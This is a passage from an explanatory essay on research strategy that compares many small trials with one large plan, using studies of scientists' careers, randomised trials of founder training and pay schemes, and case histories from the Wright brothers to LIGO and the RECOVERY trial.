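| New Jersey | 2.2 | 1.8% | −65% | −46% |
| New York | 2.5 | 2.2% | −103% | −37% |

The often-quoted gain of up to 28% therefore belongs to one laboratory, and the same change would have cost the others more than a third of their results. Even in California, trying every protein once was only slightly better than being greedy from the start. Most of the gain came from giving up the old rule, which suggests that this laboratory had been spending too many trials on exploration. Zhuo could not explain why the laboratories differed so much. (The figure below −100% is possible because the simulation made the laboratories run every available trial, even on proteins with a negative value to them. The New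 York records also contain many wrong dates.)

Better predictions would have helped more than a better rule. If the laboratories had known each protein's true chance of success, the greedy rule would have raised the value of their results by 78% to 203%. But with moderately large errors in the predictions, the New Jersey laboratory would have gained only about 5% from this rule, and with larger errors it would have done worse than before. Rules that kept exploring lost much less as the errors grew.

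These are simulations, and their "true" chances of success come from a model that Zhuo trained on the same records. They also take as given a list of proteins that officials at the National Institutes of Health largely controlled, whereas a laboratory with an unsolved problem has to write its own list. The programme does show that a 98% failure rate can be tolerable when trials are cheap and successes are unmistakable. It provides no comparison with a large plan, because the laboratories worked on thousands of separate problems and never had to stake their budget on one.

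### Exploration before a hot streak

Many scientists produce their most-cited papers close together, in what researchers call a *hot streak*. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in behaviour around the start of these streaks, using data on 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors.

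Liu and colleagues grouped each scientist's papers into topics by shared references and measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics. Ten papers score 0 if they are all on one topic, 0.30 if they are split evenly between two, and 1 if each is on a different topic. They then compared the scores before and during the streak with the scores around randomly chosen dates in the same careers.

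Scientists covered an unusually wide range of topics before a streak and an unusually narrow one during it. When exploration was followed by focus, a streak was 19.2% more likely to begin than at baseline, so a 10% chance would become about 12%. Exploration without later focus and focus without earlier exploration were both associated with a below-baseline chance. Artists and directors showed the same pattern, with increases of 20.5% and 13.8%.

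The topic that scientists settled on was less likely to be the latest, the most cited or the most popular of those they had tried. They also tended to explore in small teams and focus in larger ones. For the laboratory with twenty ideas, this resembles a year of small trials followed by a large effort on one idea that survived them, although early popularity would have been a poor guide to which idea to choose.

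However, the focus may be a result of the discovery that began the streak, since a scientist who stumbles on something important will write more papers about it, and those papers will attract citations. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for each person's usual habits, career stage and impact, but such adjustments cannot show what would have happened if a scientist had explored more or focused sooner.

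The pivot penalty and the hot-streak pattern can both be true of the same career, though they seem to support opposite advice. Exploratory papers may do badly individually but still lead the scientist to a good topic. By the time the scientist writes the much-cited papers, the topic is familiar, so their pivot scores are low. Hill and colleagues' method would then count the unsuccessful exploratory papers as large pivots and the successful papers that followed as small ones. Neither group tested this explanation by calculating pivot scores across a hot streak.

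The two groups also measured different kinds of movement. A biologist who studies three proteins with the same methods might appear to be exploring three topics, yet cite mostly the same journals and so receive a low pivot score. The exploration that precedes a streak may consist mainly of such short moves. That would fit the advice of Dashun Wang, an author of both studies, who told Physics World that scientists who pivot should anchor the new work in the conventions of either their old field or the new one.

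Neither set of records is enough to determine how long to explore, because both contain only published work. If a scientist spends three months on an idea and drops it without writing a paper, the attempt doesn't appear in either set. The explorations that appear all produced publishable work, so they were probably longer and more successful than the trials a laboratory would run to eliminate most of its ideas.

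## Experiments on pivoting and tolerance of failure

A randomised trial could show the effect of switching, which career records cannot, but few scientists would let chance decide whether they abandon their work. Researchers have instead randomised things that influence the decision, such as how company founders learn to judge an idea or how people are paid for a search.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

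Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, randomly assigned 116 Italian start-ups to two groups. Both attended ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to predict how an idea would perform and test the prediction rigorously, as scientists do, while the other followed its intuitions. Over about a year, the scientific group performed better and was more likely to pivot to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out.

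*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines this trial with three new ones, for a total of 759 firms. The new trials took place in Milan, Turin (where the firms were more technical) and London (where some were already established). Novelli and Spina (2021) describe the London course as 21 hours of training in seven sessions.

The two groups had the same instructors and about 80% of the same course content, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials. Both groups heard about the value of data, experiments and pivots. For example, all the founders learned to fill in a one-page chart of their business, covering customers, costs and sources of revenue. The ordinary group used the chart to get an overview. The scientific group had to explain why each part should create value, turn the explanation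 into hypotheses, and design surveys or experiments to test them.

One London founder who sold consumer electronics believed that customers wanted a solution to a problem and did not care about technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as ordinary products.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They recorded a radical pivot whenever a firm made a major change to what it offered or whom it served. The table compares the scientific group with the ordinary group.

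| Trial | Firms | Share that dropped the project | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The clearest effect was that more founders dropped their projects. About 39% of the scientific group did so during the study, compared with about 29% of the ordinary group, and they did so 2.7 weeks earlier on average. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit, because it frees founders to do something better. But nobody could observe what the abandoned ideas would have earned, so the trials don't show that the founders dropped the right ones.

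The effect on revenue was positive in all four trials, but only in Turin was it clearly different from zero. The evidence from the four trials combined is stronger (p = 0.03), though a few firms could account for much of the effect. Many firms earned nothing, while the most successful earned about €1.5 million, enough to raise the average of a group of 380 firms by €3,900. According to Innovation Growth Lab, the scientific group in the second Milan trial earned more on average but was no more likely to earn any revenue.

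### Whether a few pivots did better than none or many

The increase in pivots in the first trial did not recur in the later ones. Across all four trials, the training barely changed the average number of pivots, but it raised the share of firms that pivoted exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the share that pivoted more than twice by 3.7 points. It had no clear effect on the shares that pivoted twice or not at all.

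Camuffo and colleagues suggest two reasons. Founders with a theory can rank their ideas in advance, so they try the best ones first and expect less from each later pivot. They also become more aware of how an idea could fail, so they demand stronger evidence before committing to it.

In an invented example, 50% of scientific founders pivot after their first idea, 30% of those who reach a second idea pivot again, and 10% of those who reach a third pivot a third time. Ordinary founders have a 40% chance of pivoting after each idea. Scientific founders are therefore more likely to pivot exactly once (35% against 24%) and less likely to pivot three times (1.5% against 6.4%).

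This explanation came after the results, and the team's reading of the data has changed. The first trial's report emphasised more pivots, an earlier draft of the replication emphasised fewer, and the published version emphasises one or two. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that more firms in the scientific group closed, and closed sooner, and a closed firm can't pivot a third time. Only about 46 firms (6%) pivoted more than twice. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only this replication of the first trial, and largely the same team carried it out.

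The evidence that a few pivots lead to better results is weak. Among founders in the scientific group, those who pivoted once performed better than those who pivoted more often. The ordinary group showed no such pattern. In the full sample, revenue was almost unrelated to the number of pivots, with a correlation of −0.04.

The trials randomised who received the training, but founders chose how often to pivot. A founder whose first pivot leads to a profitable idea has no reason to pivot again, while one whose new idea also fails may keep switching. Firms with one pivot could therefore do better even if the number of pivots had no effect on revenue.

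Both groups in the trials learned to run tests, so the trials also don't compare many small tests with one large plan. They compare tests that follow from a stated theory with tests that founders used as they saw fit. The training raised founders' scores for scientific behaviour by only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 5, so even this difference was modest.

### Paying people to search

For many researchers, an employer or funder decides what happens to them when an idea fails. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the effect of such decisions in a laboratory at Harvard, where participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of lemon and sugar, then saw their profit.

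In a letter, the previous manager described a good strategy for selling in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different product. A participant who moved there without changing at least two other choices would earn less than with the old strategy. Small changes to the old strategy brought only small gains.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage of 50 experimental francs (50 US cents) per round. Another received half of their profits from all 20 rounds. A third received half of their profits from only the last ten rounds, so early failures did not reduce their pay.

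| Pay scheme | Participants | In the best location at the end | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 102 francs |
| Share of all profits | 46 | 40% | 96 francs |
| Share of late profits only | 47 | 80% | 111 francs |

Participants who shared only in late profits made the most money for the business, although they were paid less on average than the others. They also searched more widely at the start, choosing a location other than the business district 82% of the time in the first ten rounds, compared with 60% for participants on a fixed wage and 51% for those who shared in all profits.

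An example with invented numbers shows why the schemes had different effects. Suppose the old strategy earns 100 francs per round. A participant can instead spend the first ten rounds searching for a better one, earning an average profit of 80 francs per round. The search has a 60% chance of finding a strategy that earns 150 francs in each of the last ten rounds. If it fails, the participant goes back to the old strategy. Total pay would be as follows.

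| Pay scheme | No search | Search succeeds | Search fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 1,000 francs | 1,000 francs | 1,000 francs |
| Share of all profits | 1,000 francs | 1,150 francs | 900 francs |
| Share of late profits only | 500 francs | 750 francs | 500 francs |

Under the fixed wage, searching neither lowered nor raised a participant's pay. Many participants on this scheme tried to finish with as little effort as possible. They tried many things but learned less from them. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 under the other schemes, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of those who shared in late profits.

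Under the share of all profits, searching in the example brings in an average of 1,050 francs, compared with 1,000 for staying put, so a participant who cared only about the average would search. Someone who disliked risk might still prefer the certain 1,000, since the search has a 40% chance of costing 100 francs. The share of late profits removes this risk, because a failed search leaves pay unchanged.

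The results partly support this explanation. Among participants who shared in all profits, the more risk-averse were significantly less likely to find the best location, while risk aversion made no clear difference under the other two schemes. But even the less risk-averse did worse with a share of all profits than with a share of late profits. Ederer and Manso suggest that participants could also have searched less because they were pessimistic about what they would find.

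### The threat of being stopped early

Two more groups also received half of their late profits, but anyone who had earned less than 800 francs after ten rounds had to stop. Participants could reach this threshold by keeping the old strategy. The threat of having to stop reduced the share of early choices outside the business district from 82% to 47%. Of those who continued past round ten, only 45% finished in the best location.

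The second group would receive 250 francs if the experiment stopped early. This payment raised the share of early choices in other locations to 59%, and 65% of the survivors finished in the best location. The benefit of the payment is less certain than the harm of the threat, because the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant when Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared locations after ten rounds.

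Participants may also have taken the pay scheme as a hint about whether searching was worthwhile. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other people two of the schemes, and a die roll determined which one each person got. Of those assigned the scheme that paid a share of late profits, 69% finished in the best location, so the scheme still worked well when people knew it was assigned at random.

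*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, Jiang and Li, 2025) is a registered repeat of the experiment with at least 379 participants in Shanghai and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

The main limitation is that Ederer and Manso designed the game so that a better location existed and participants could find it within minutes. If the business district had been the best location, the participants who searched most would have earned the least. The experiment therefore shows how to make people search more, but not how much searching is worthwhile on a real problem.

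### Long and flexible funding in biology

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, treats its scientists much like the participants who shared only in late profits. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a non-randomised study, compared 73 biologists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

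An ordinary NIH grant paid for a specified project, typically for three to five years, and renewal depended heavily on results. HHMI usually appointed a scientist for five years and let the scientist change projects freely. It ended about 15% of appointments at the first review. A scientist's achievements had little bearing on that decision but mattered much more at the second review. Scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

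Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work. Their topics overlapped with their earlier ones about 10% less than the other scientists' did. They had more successes despite changing topics more, in contrast to the usual pivot penalty.

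Azoulay and colleagues interpret the increase in flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks, but someone who writes 39% more papers of the same quality would also be expected to write about 39% more flops. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods, but it suggests that flops were no larger a share of the work than before. The evidence that top papers became a larger share is stronger, since they increased much more than total output.

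The benefits took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the HHMI scientists and comparable prize winners produced papers at about the same rate, so an evaluation at the end of a three-year grant would probably have found no effect.

### Whether HHMI chose better scientists

HHMI looks for people who have already had a major success, so its scientists might have outperformed the prize winners even without its money. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists had published 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners, according to the blog Nintil, which examined the study in detail.

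Azoulay and colleagues tried to correct for this in two steps. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from earlier papers, NIH funding, career stage and other characteristics, and gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance. A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They left out four HHMI scientists whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment. Second, they compared changes in each scientist's output, to remove fixed differences in ability.

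This method can correct only for what is in the records. HHMI's judges also studied the candidates' work and plans closely, and might have recognised promise that citation counts missed. Nintil points out that the estimated chances of appointment explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed.

Nintil compares the problem to choosing investment managers by their past returns. Some have done well through skill and others through luck, but their records look the same. If HHMI could identify the skilled scientists, the prize winners with matching records would include more of the lucky ones, whose results would later fall back towards the average. The gap between the two groups would then widen even if HHMI's money had no effect. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline.

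The estimated effect also depends on the method. A simpler comparison of changes, without the weights, gives 43% more top papers instead of 96%. Nintil considers the 43% figure less prone to bias. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the 96% figure because the simpler comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, but the HHMI scientists had been unusually productive just before their appointments. Neither method can rule out that the judges foresaw who would do well.

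Even if the whole effect is real, it may come from money as well as freedom. HHMI scientists had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

NIH's Pioneer Awards give unusually creative scientists five years of funding for a broad research programme. Nintil discusses an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated papers by the winners and several comparison groups. The experts rated the winners' work above that of unsuccessful finalists and about as highly as that of HHMI scientists. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total.

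The finalists started with slightly weaker records, so they were not a perfect comparison group either. About 80% of unsuccessful applicants still found ways to pursue their proposed idea at least in part, and 24% pursued it in full. An award can therefore support excellent research that would have happened without it.

### Problems without customers or quick tests

The founders could ask customers what they wanted, and the memory-card seller could see sales change within months. A researcher whose problem has no customers can still write down why an approach should work and decide in advance which result would be a reason to drop it. But the training made founders more willing to quit, which helps only if the tests can distinguish good ideas from bad ones. Tests with very low power miss most good ideas, as in the A/B-testing example, and there is no evidence from the founder trials that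 being more willing to quit would help when tests are that poor.

Rewarding late success is also difficult if nobody can recognise it. Participants at the lemonade stand saw their exact profit after every round, and HHMI could judge its biologists by papers that other laboratories had used. If a result can't be checked for decades, a funder can still tolerate failure but can't reliably identify success to reward. This is closest to the experiment's fixed wage, under which people searched less carefully. A funder could reward intermediate results instead, but researchers might then choose the problems that produce them soonest.

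Tolerance of failure seems to conflict with the advice to run many trials and stop the weak ones early. Nintil cites a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending those that show little promise. The list of projects is fixed in the model, but researchers who expect an early cut may never propose a project that needs a long time to show results, just as participants under threat stayed in the business district.

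A funder can avoid some of this conflict by separating its support for a researcher from its support for a particular approach. Scientists with long HHMI appointments could abandon a failing approach without losing their income or asking permission. This makes it easier to admit that an approach has failed, but it would not help a researcher who can't tell whether it has.

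## Case histories from science and engineering

People who argue for small trials or for large plans often cite famous stories, such as the Wright brothers' gliders or the atomic bomb. Because of survivorship bias, no number of famous cases can give a base rate, but the seven cases below can show how each strategy works in practice. In each case, somebody also tried a rival strategy on the same or a similar problem. Statistics on drugs and dams lack that comparison.

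### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years by 1903, according to *The Aerodrome Fraud* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 1896 one of his unpiloted models, a 25-pound steam-powered machine, flew about 3,300 feet. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person. By late 1900 he employed a chief engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters, and the first half of the money soon ran out (Grinder and Cooper 2017, *Winning Without Subsidies*).

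Langley designed the full-size aircraft by enlarging his models. Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* explains that this failed because the loads on an aircraft's frame grow much faster than its size, so a frame that held together as a model was too weak at four times the size. The aircraft also lacked adequate controls for a pilot, which the models had never needed. On 7 October 1903 it fell into the Potomac River after a catapult launch from a houseboat, and it fell in again on a second attempt on 8 December.

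Langley blamed the launching mechanism for both crashes of his full-size aircraft, according to *Rebuilding a Reputation*. He had already asked for another $25,000, but the Army refused and concluded that a useful machine was still years away. The Wright brothers flew nine days after his second crash. Langley could learn little from the two trials because each tested the frame, controls and launcher together, and he could not tell from the wreckage which had failed.

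Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Ohio, worked on the problem of flight one part at a time. They began with gliders, but their 1901 glider performed much worse than they had expected from published data. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* points out that at one glider a year, they might have needed several lifetimes to find a good design. So they built a wind tunnel, with instruments made from old hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes.

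The Wright brothers spent a month smoothing the airflow in their wind tunnel. According to one NASA history, they then tested more than 200 small wings in two months and studied 50 designs in detail. Another NASA history gives 100 to 200 wings and about 30 designs. In the detailed tests they changed only one feature at a time, so they knew what had caused each difference. This was much like successive halving, with a first round that took very little time and effort per wing.

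The brothers used the results to design their 1902 glider, which had controls for turning, banking and pitching. They flew it more than 300 times according to NASA, or nearly a thousand according to Smithsonian's *The Wright Brothers*. They built an aircraft with an engine only after these flights.

*They Wouldn't Believe* reports that Orville Wright later put the brothers' cash spending at less than $1,000, including train fares. With wages for their own labour, the total would have been less than $2,000. Langley spent about $70,000, at least 35 times that total.

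Both strategies had failed several times before the Wrights succeeded with many small trials. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recall that the inventor Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and that a machine built with French government money also failed. Otto Lilienthal, who had made some 2,000 glides in Germany, died in a glider crash, as did one of his followers.

### Paul MacCready's repairable aircraft

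In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. Nobody had won it by 1976, although Kremer had raised it to £50,000, or about $86,000. The American engineer Paul MacCready recalled in an interview for the Caltech Archives that large teams had built about a dozen aircraft. The British machines were elegant and complicated, and a crash could ground one for six months.

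MacCready first sketched similar designs, saw that they would not win, and gave up without building anything. Then, on holiday, he thought of tripling a hang glider's dimensions without adding weight, which would give it nine times the wing area. Because lift depends on area times the square of speed, the glider could stay up at a third of the speed. It would also lose height at a third of the rate, so the power it needed would fall from 1.25 horsepower to about 0.4, which a good cyclist could produce.

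MacCready's aircraft, the Gossamer Condor, had a 96-foot wing made mainly of aluminium tubes, wire and plastic film, and weighed about 70 pounds. It flew at about 10 miles an hour, a few feet above the ground, so the team could risk crashing it. If a tube broke, they could tape a broom handle in its place and take off again in five minutes, MacCready said in a joint lecture (MacCready and Langford, 1998, *Human-Powered Flight*). When turbulence from a crop-dusting plane snapped a wing, the repair took a few hours, according to Sports Illustrated's *On Gossamer Wings, One of Those Things* (1977).

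Repair time matters a great deal to a team that needs many crashes to learn. Repairs after twenty crashes would take ten years at six months each, but only a few weeks at a day each. *The Gossamers* notes that the Condor soon had more flight time than all other human-powered aircraft combined. Counts of its early flights differ. MacCready remembered about 150 at the team's first airfield, while a drawing in SoarTech (1987) gives 332 for the version flown there.

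The early Condor could stay up for two and a half minutes but could not turn. Lambie's *Gossamer Condor* (1978) describes how the team tried a sail on top, flaps to slow one wing, rudders on the wing tips and a tail at the back, none of which worked. Computer analysis confirmed the problem but did not produce a solution. MacCready suspected that the huge, light wing was dragging along a mass of air much heavier than the aircraft. To test this, he pushed a small balsa-wood model around his swimming pool, where the denser water exaggerated the effect, and he had the main answer in five minutes.

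The team made the wing tips narrower and discovered they had to twist the wings in the opposite direction from a normal aircraft's. They also tried a thicker wing, found it flew worse, and rebuilt the old one in two weeks. On 23 August 1977, roughly a year after MacCready's holiday, the cyclist Bryan Allen flew the course in about seven and a half minutes and won the prize.

A Japanese team had been working for 12 years by then. Sports Illustrated reports that its aircraft flew 1.3 miles in January 1977, but the pilot reached the end of the runway and could not turn around. The team was close to winning, so success was still possible with slow trials.

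MacCready's advantage came partly from fast repairs and partly from a better idea for the aircraft, which required a light structure that happened to be easy to mend. Team member James Burke wrote in a case study reprinted in SoarTech that the team kept the original basic layout through hundreds of flights and many crashes. MacCready made his one large pivot on paper, before he had built anything, then kept to a single approach and changed its details.

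### The ammonia catalyst at BASF

In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber offered the German company BASF a way to make ammonia, the starting material for fertiliser, from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. BASF had been trying to capture nitrogen from the air using compounds called cyanides and nitrides. It dropped that work in 1909 in favour of Haber's method, according to *Mittasch, Alwin*. A rival process using electric arcs was already running in Norway.

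Haber's reaction needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. The best one he found was osmium, but the world's supply was only a few kilograms. Uranium also worked, but oxygen and water ruined it. In *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) lists three problems that his team at BASF worked on at the same time: obtaining cheap gases, finding a practical catalyst, and building equipment that could survive the heat and pressure.

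To find a catalyst, BASF built 24 small test reactors and ran them day and night for years, eventually completing about 20,000 tests. These led to cheap catalysts made of iron mixed with small amounts of other substances. The chemist Alwin Mittasch guided the search with a theory about which mixtures might work, based partly on the nitride research that BASF had abandoned.

Bosch's figure of 20,000 tests includes those that improved the catalysts after their discovery, so it does not mean that the odds against each test were 20,000 to one. He quotes a patent from April 1910 that already describes the new mixtures.

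Air kept the small reactors' outer walls cool, so they lasted, and the team didn't discover the worst problem until it built the first two larger reactor tubes. Both burst after 80 hours. If they had contained osmium instead of the new catalyst, the explosions would have destroyed the world's supply.

Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, looked at the broken steel under a microscope and saw that hydrogen had removed its carbon and made it brittle. After several attempts to protect the steel failed, he redesigned the tube with two layers. A thin lining of soft steel kept most of the gas in, and a strong outer jacket withstood the pressure. Small holes in the jacket let hydrogen that leaked through the lining escape before it could damage the jacket. The first reactor of this kind dates from March 1911. The full plant opened on 9 September 1913, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte!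 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*.

BASF could run thousands of catalyst tests without waiting for a working full-size reactor, and it could redesign the reactor without restarting the catalyst search. But even a perfect catalyst was useless without the gases and the reactor steel, so the many small trials depended on a large company committing to one process and paying for all three lines of work at once.

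### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. It is the standard example of a large plan, but its managers pursued more than one way to reach the goal. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which had to come from a nuclear reactor. In 1942 the project's scientific leaders recommended working on three ways to separate uranium and two kinds of reactor at the same time.

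The managers soon dropped centrifuges, one of the separation methods, and chose graphite over heavy water for the main reactors. They built two uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one using magnets (about $478 million) and the other forcing gas through fine barriers (about $512 million). The plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, cost about $390 million. In 1944 the managers added a third uranium plant for about $16 million, using a method the Navy had been developing separately.

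Each uranium plant had serious trouble, and none would have produced enough bomb material on its own by the summer of 1945, so the managers connected them in sequence. The new plant raised the share of uranium-235 slightly, the gas plant raised it further, and the magnetic plant completed the separation. Planners had started the methods as competitors, but the partly enriched uranium from one turned out to be useful as feed for the next.

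The plutonium bomb needed a larger change. Designers at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. In spring 1944 a group under the physicist Emilio Segrè measured the first plutonium samples from a reactor and found much more of an unwanted isotope than in earlier samples made in particle accelerators. A gun would have been too slow, because the plutonium would have started to react before the pieces were fully together and blown itself apart with little force.

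Los Alamos abandoned its gun-type plutonium bomb in July 1944 and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943 as a side project. The enlarged teams fired explosives around dummy metal cores and recorded the collapse with X-rays, high-speed cameras and other instruments. They achieved the project's goal of a working weapon on 16 July 1945, a year after the change of plan, when they tested a complete bomb in the New Mexico desert. The following month the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people.

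The project therefore had the goal and budget of a large plan, but its managers pursued that goal through many trials. The government committed to one goal for years and paid for plants that would produce nothing until they were nearly complete. The managers ran rival methods in parallel and changed the bomb's design after a cheap measurement on a tiny sample. As in Nelson's model, they paid for extra approaches because time was worth more to them than money.

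German physicists pursued a narrower range of options. In 1941 they concluded from a misleading measurement that graphite would not work in a reactor, so they relied on scarce heavy water. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. But Germany also spent a tiny fraction of what the United States did and fought the war with fewer resources, so one bad choice cannot explain the whole difference in results.

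### LIGO

Violent events, such as the collision of two black holes, send out ripples in space called gravitational waves. In the 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber tried to detect them with large aluminium cylinders, which should ring very faintly when a wave passes. He reported detections in 1969. Several other groups built similar detectors, which an ordinary laboratory could afford, but could not reproduce his results. These small trials produced a false success and then a series of failures that did not settle whether stronger waves were simply rare.

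The physicist Rainer Weiss analysed a different method in 1972. It splits a laser beam in two, sends the halves down two long arms at right angles, and reflects them back. A gravitational wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other, so the returning beams no longer match. This method became the basis of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, which has two sites in the United States and arms 4 kilometres long. The National Science Foundation approved LIGO in 1990. Construction began in 1994, and the detectors observed on and off from 2002 to 2010 without finding a wave.

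The team then spent about five years replacing most of the equipment. On 14 September 2015, a few days before the first official run of the new detectors, they recorded a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. The wave changed the length of the arms by about 4 × 10^−18 metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. The National Science Foundation had by then spent about $1.1 billion over some 40 years. LIGO and its partner observatories have since reported more than 200 signals.

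More small detectors would have been a poor substitute for upgrading LIGO. If the noise in each detector is independent, averaging the data from n identical detectors improves sensitivity by a factor of the square root of n, so a tenfold gain would take 100 detectors. A single detector ten times as sensitive can detect sources ten times as far away in every direction, so it covers 1,000 times as much space. The upgraded LIGO started out about three times as sensitive as the old one, so it could search about 27 times the volume and cover in one day what had previously taken almost four weeks.

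LIGO's eight years without a detection were weak evidence against the plan. Its leaders had proposed two stages and had said that the first might well detect nothing. They also had good reason to think gravitational waves existed. From 1974 onwards, astronomers had tracked a pair of dead stars whose orbit was shrinking at the rate Einstein's theory predicted for stars losing energy to such waves. The doubts were about the engineering and how often strong waves would arrive.

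The team found other ways to get feedback during the long wait. Researchers developed lasers, mirrors and control systems on prototypes with much shorter arms. In 2010 a few members secretly added a fake signal to the data to see whether the others would notice. The others found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. This showed that the team could recognise a signal, although they had not yet detected a real one.

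### Candidate genes and genome-wide studies

In the 1990s and early 2000s many geneticists looked for the causes of common diseases by testing one *candidate gene* at a time. They chose a gene that seemed relevant, such as, for depression, one involved in brain chemistry, and compared its variants in a few hundred patients and a few hundred healthy people. The studies were quick and cheap. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed more than 600 reported links between gene variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of these links at least three times, and only six of the 166 had replicated consistently.

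The low replication rate would be expected if most variants have tiny effects. Suppose a variant found on 30% of chromosomes raises the odds of a disease by 5%. A study of 500 patients and 500 healthy people would have about an 8% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, compared with a 5% chance for a variant with no effect. If one in 100 tested variants has an effect this size and the rest have none, about 98% of the positive results would be false.

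A genome-wide association study tests around a million variants across all the chromosomes in the same group of people. With so many tests, some variants could pass by luck, so geneticists require a p-value below 5 × 10^−8 (one in 20 million). A study would need about 59,000 patients and as many healthy people to have an even chance of meeting that standard for the variant in the example. No single clinic could recruit that many, so research groups in many countries pooled their data.

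For some diseases the change produced results immediately. In 2007 a British consortium compared 3,000 shared controls with 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases, and found 24 genetic links. Depression took longer. A pooled study of 9,240 patients found no links in 2013, but a study of more than 246,000 patients found 102 variants linked to it in 2019.

The depression researchers kept the same idea throughout those six years and only added people. Results began to appear once the samples were large enough. Successive halving would have eliminated their approach in 2013. But there was already some evidence that sample size was the obstacle, because schizophrenia researchers were finding more links as they added patients.

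In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people. As a group, these genes were no more closely linked to depression than genes chosen without any theory. Hundreds of papers had built on these candidates, and some researchers had spent much of their careers on them.

Genome-wide studies require a lot of money and people, but each also consists of a million small trials. They centralise data collection. Every group measures its participants in a compatible way, so data from 1,000 patients in Norway can be combined with data from 1,000 in Japan, with allowance for differences in ancestry. Candidate-gene studies often differed in the variant, disease definition or subgroup they reported, so even studies of the same gene were hard to combine.

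### RECOVERY and the small COVID-19 trials

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors around the world started many trials of possible treatments. In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration examined more than 2,000 treatment groups in such trials and judged that only about 5% belonged to trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

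The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020, with an initial grant of about £2.1 million. It kept the paperwork short and mainly measured whether patients died within 28 days. By mid-June it had enrolled more than 11,500 patients from about 175 hospitals and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to the drug, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care alone.

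A trial with 100 patients in each group would have had only about a 7% chance of detecting that difference. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 3,700 in each. If 100 hospitals had each run a trial with 200 patients, on average about seven would have reported that the drug worked, one that it did harm, and the rest that there was no clear difference. One trial with the same 20,000 patients would have detected the benefit more than 99% of the time.

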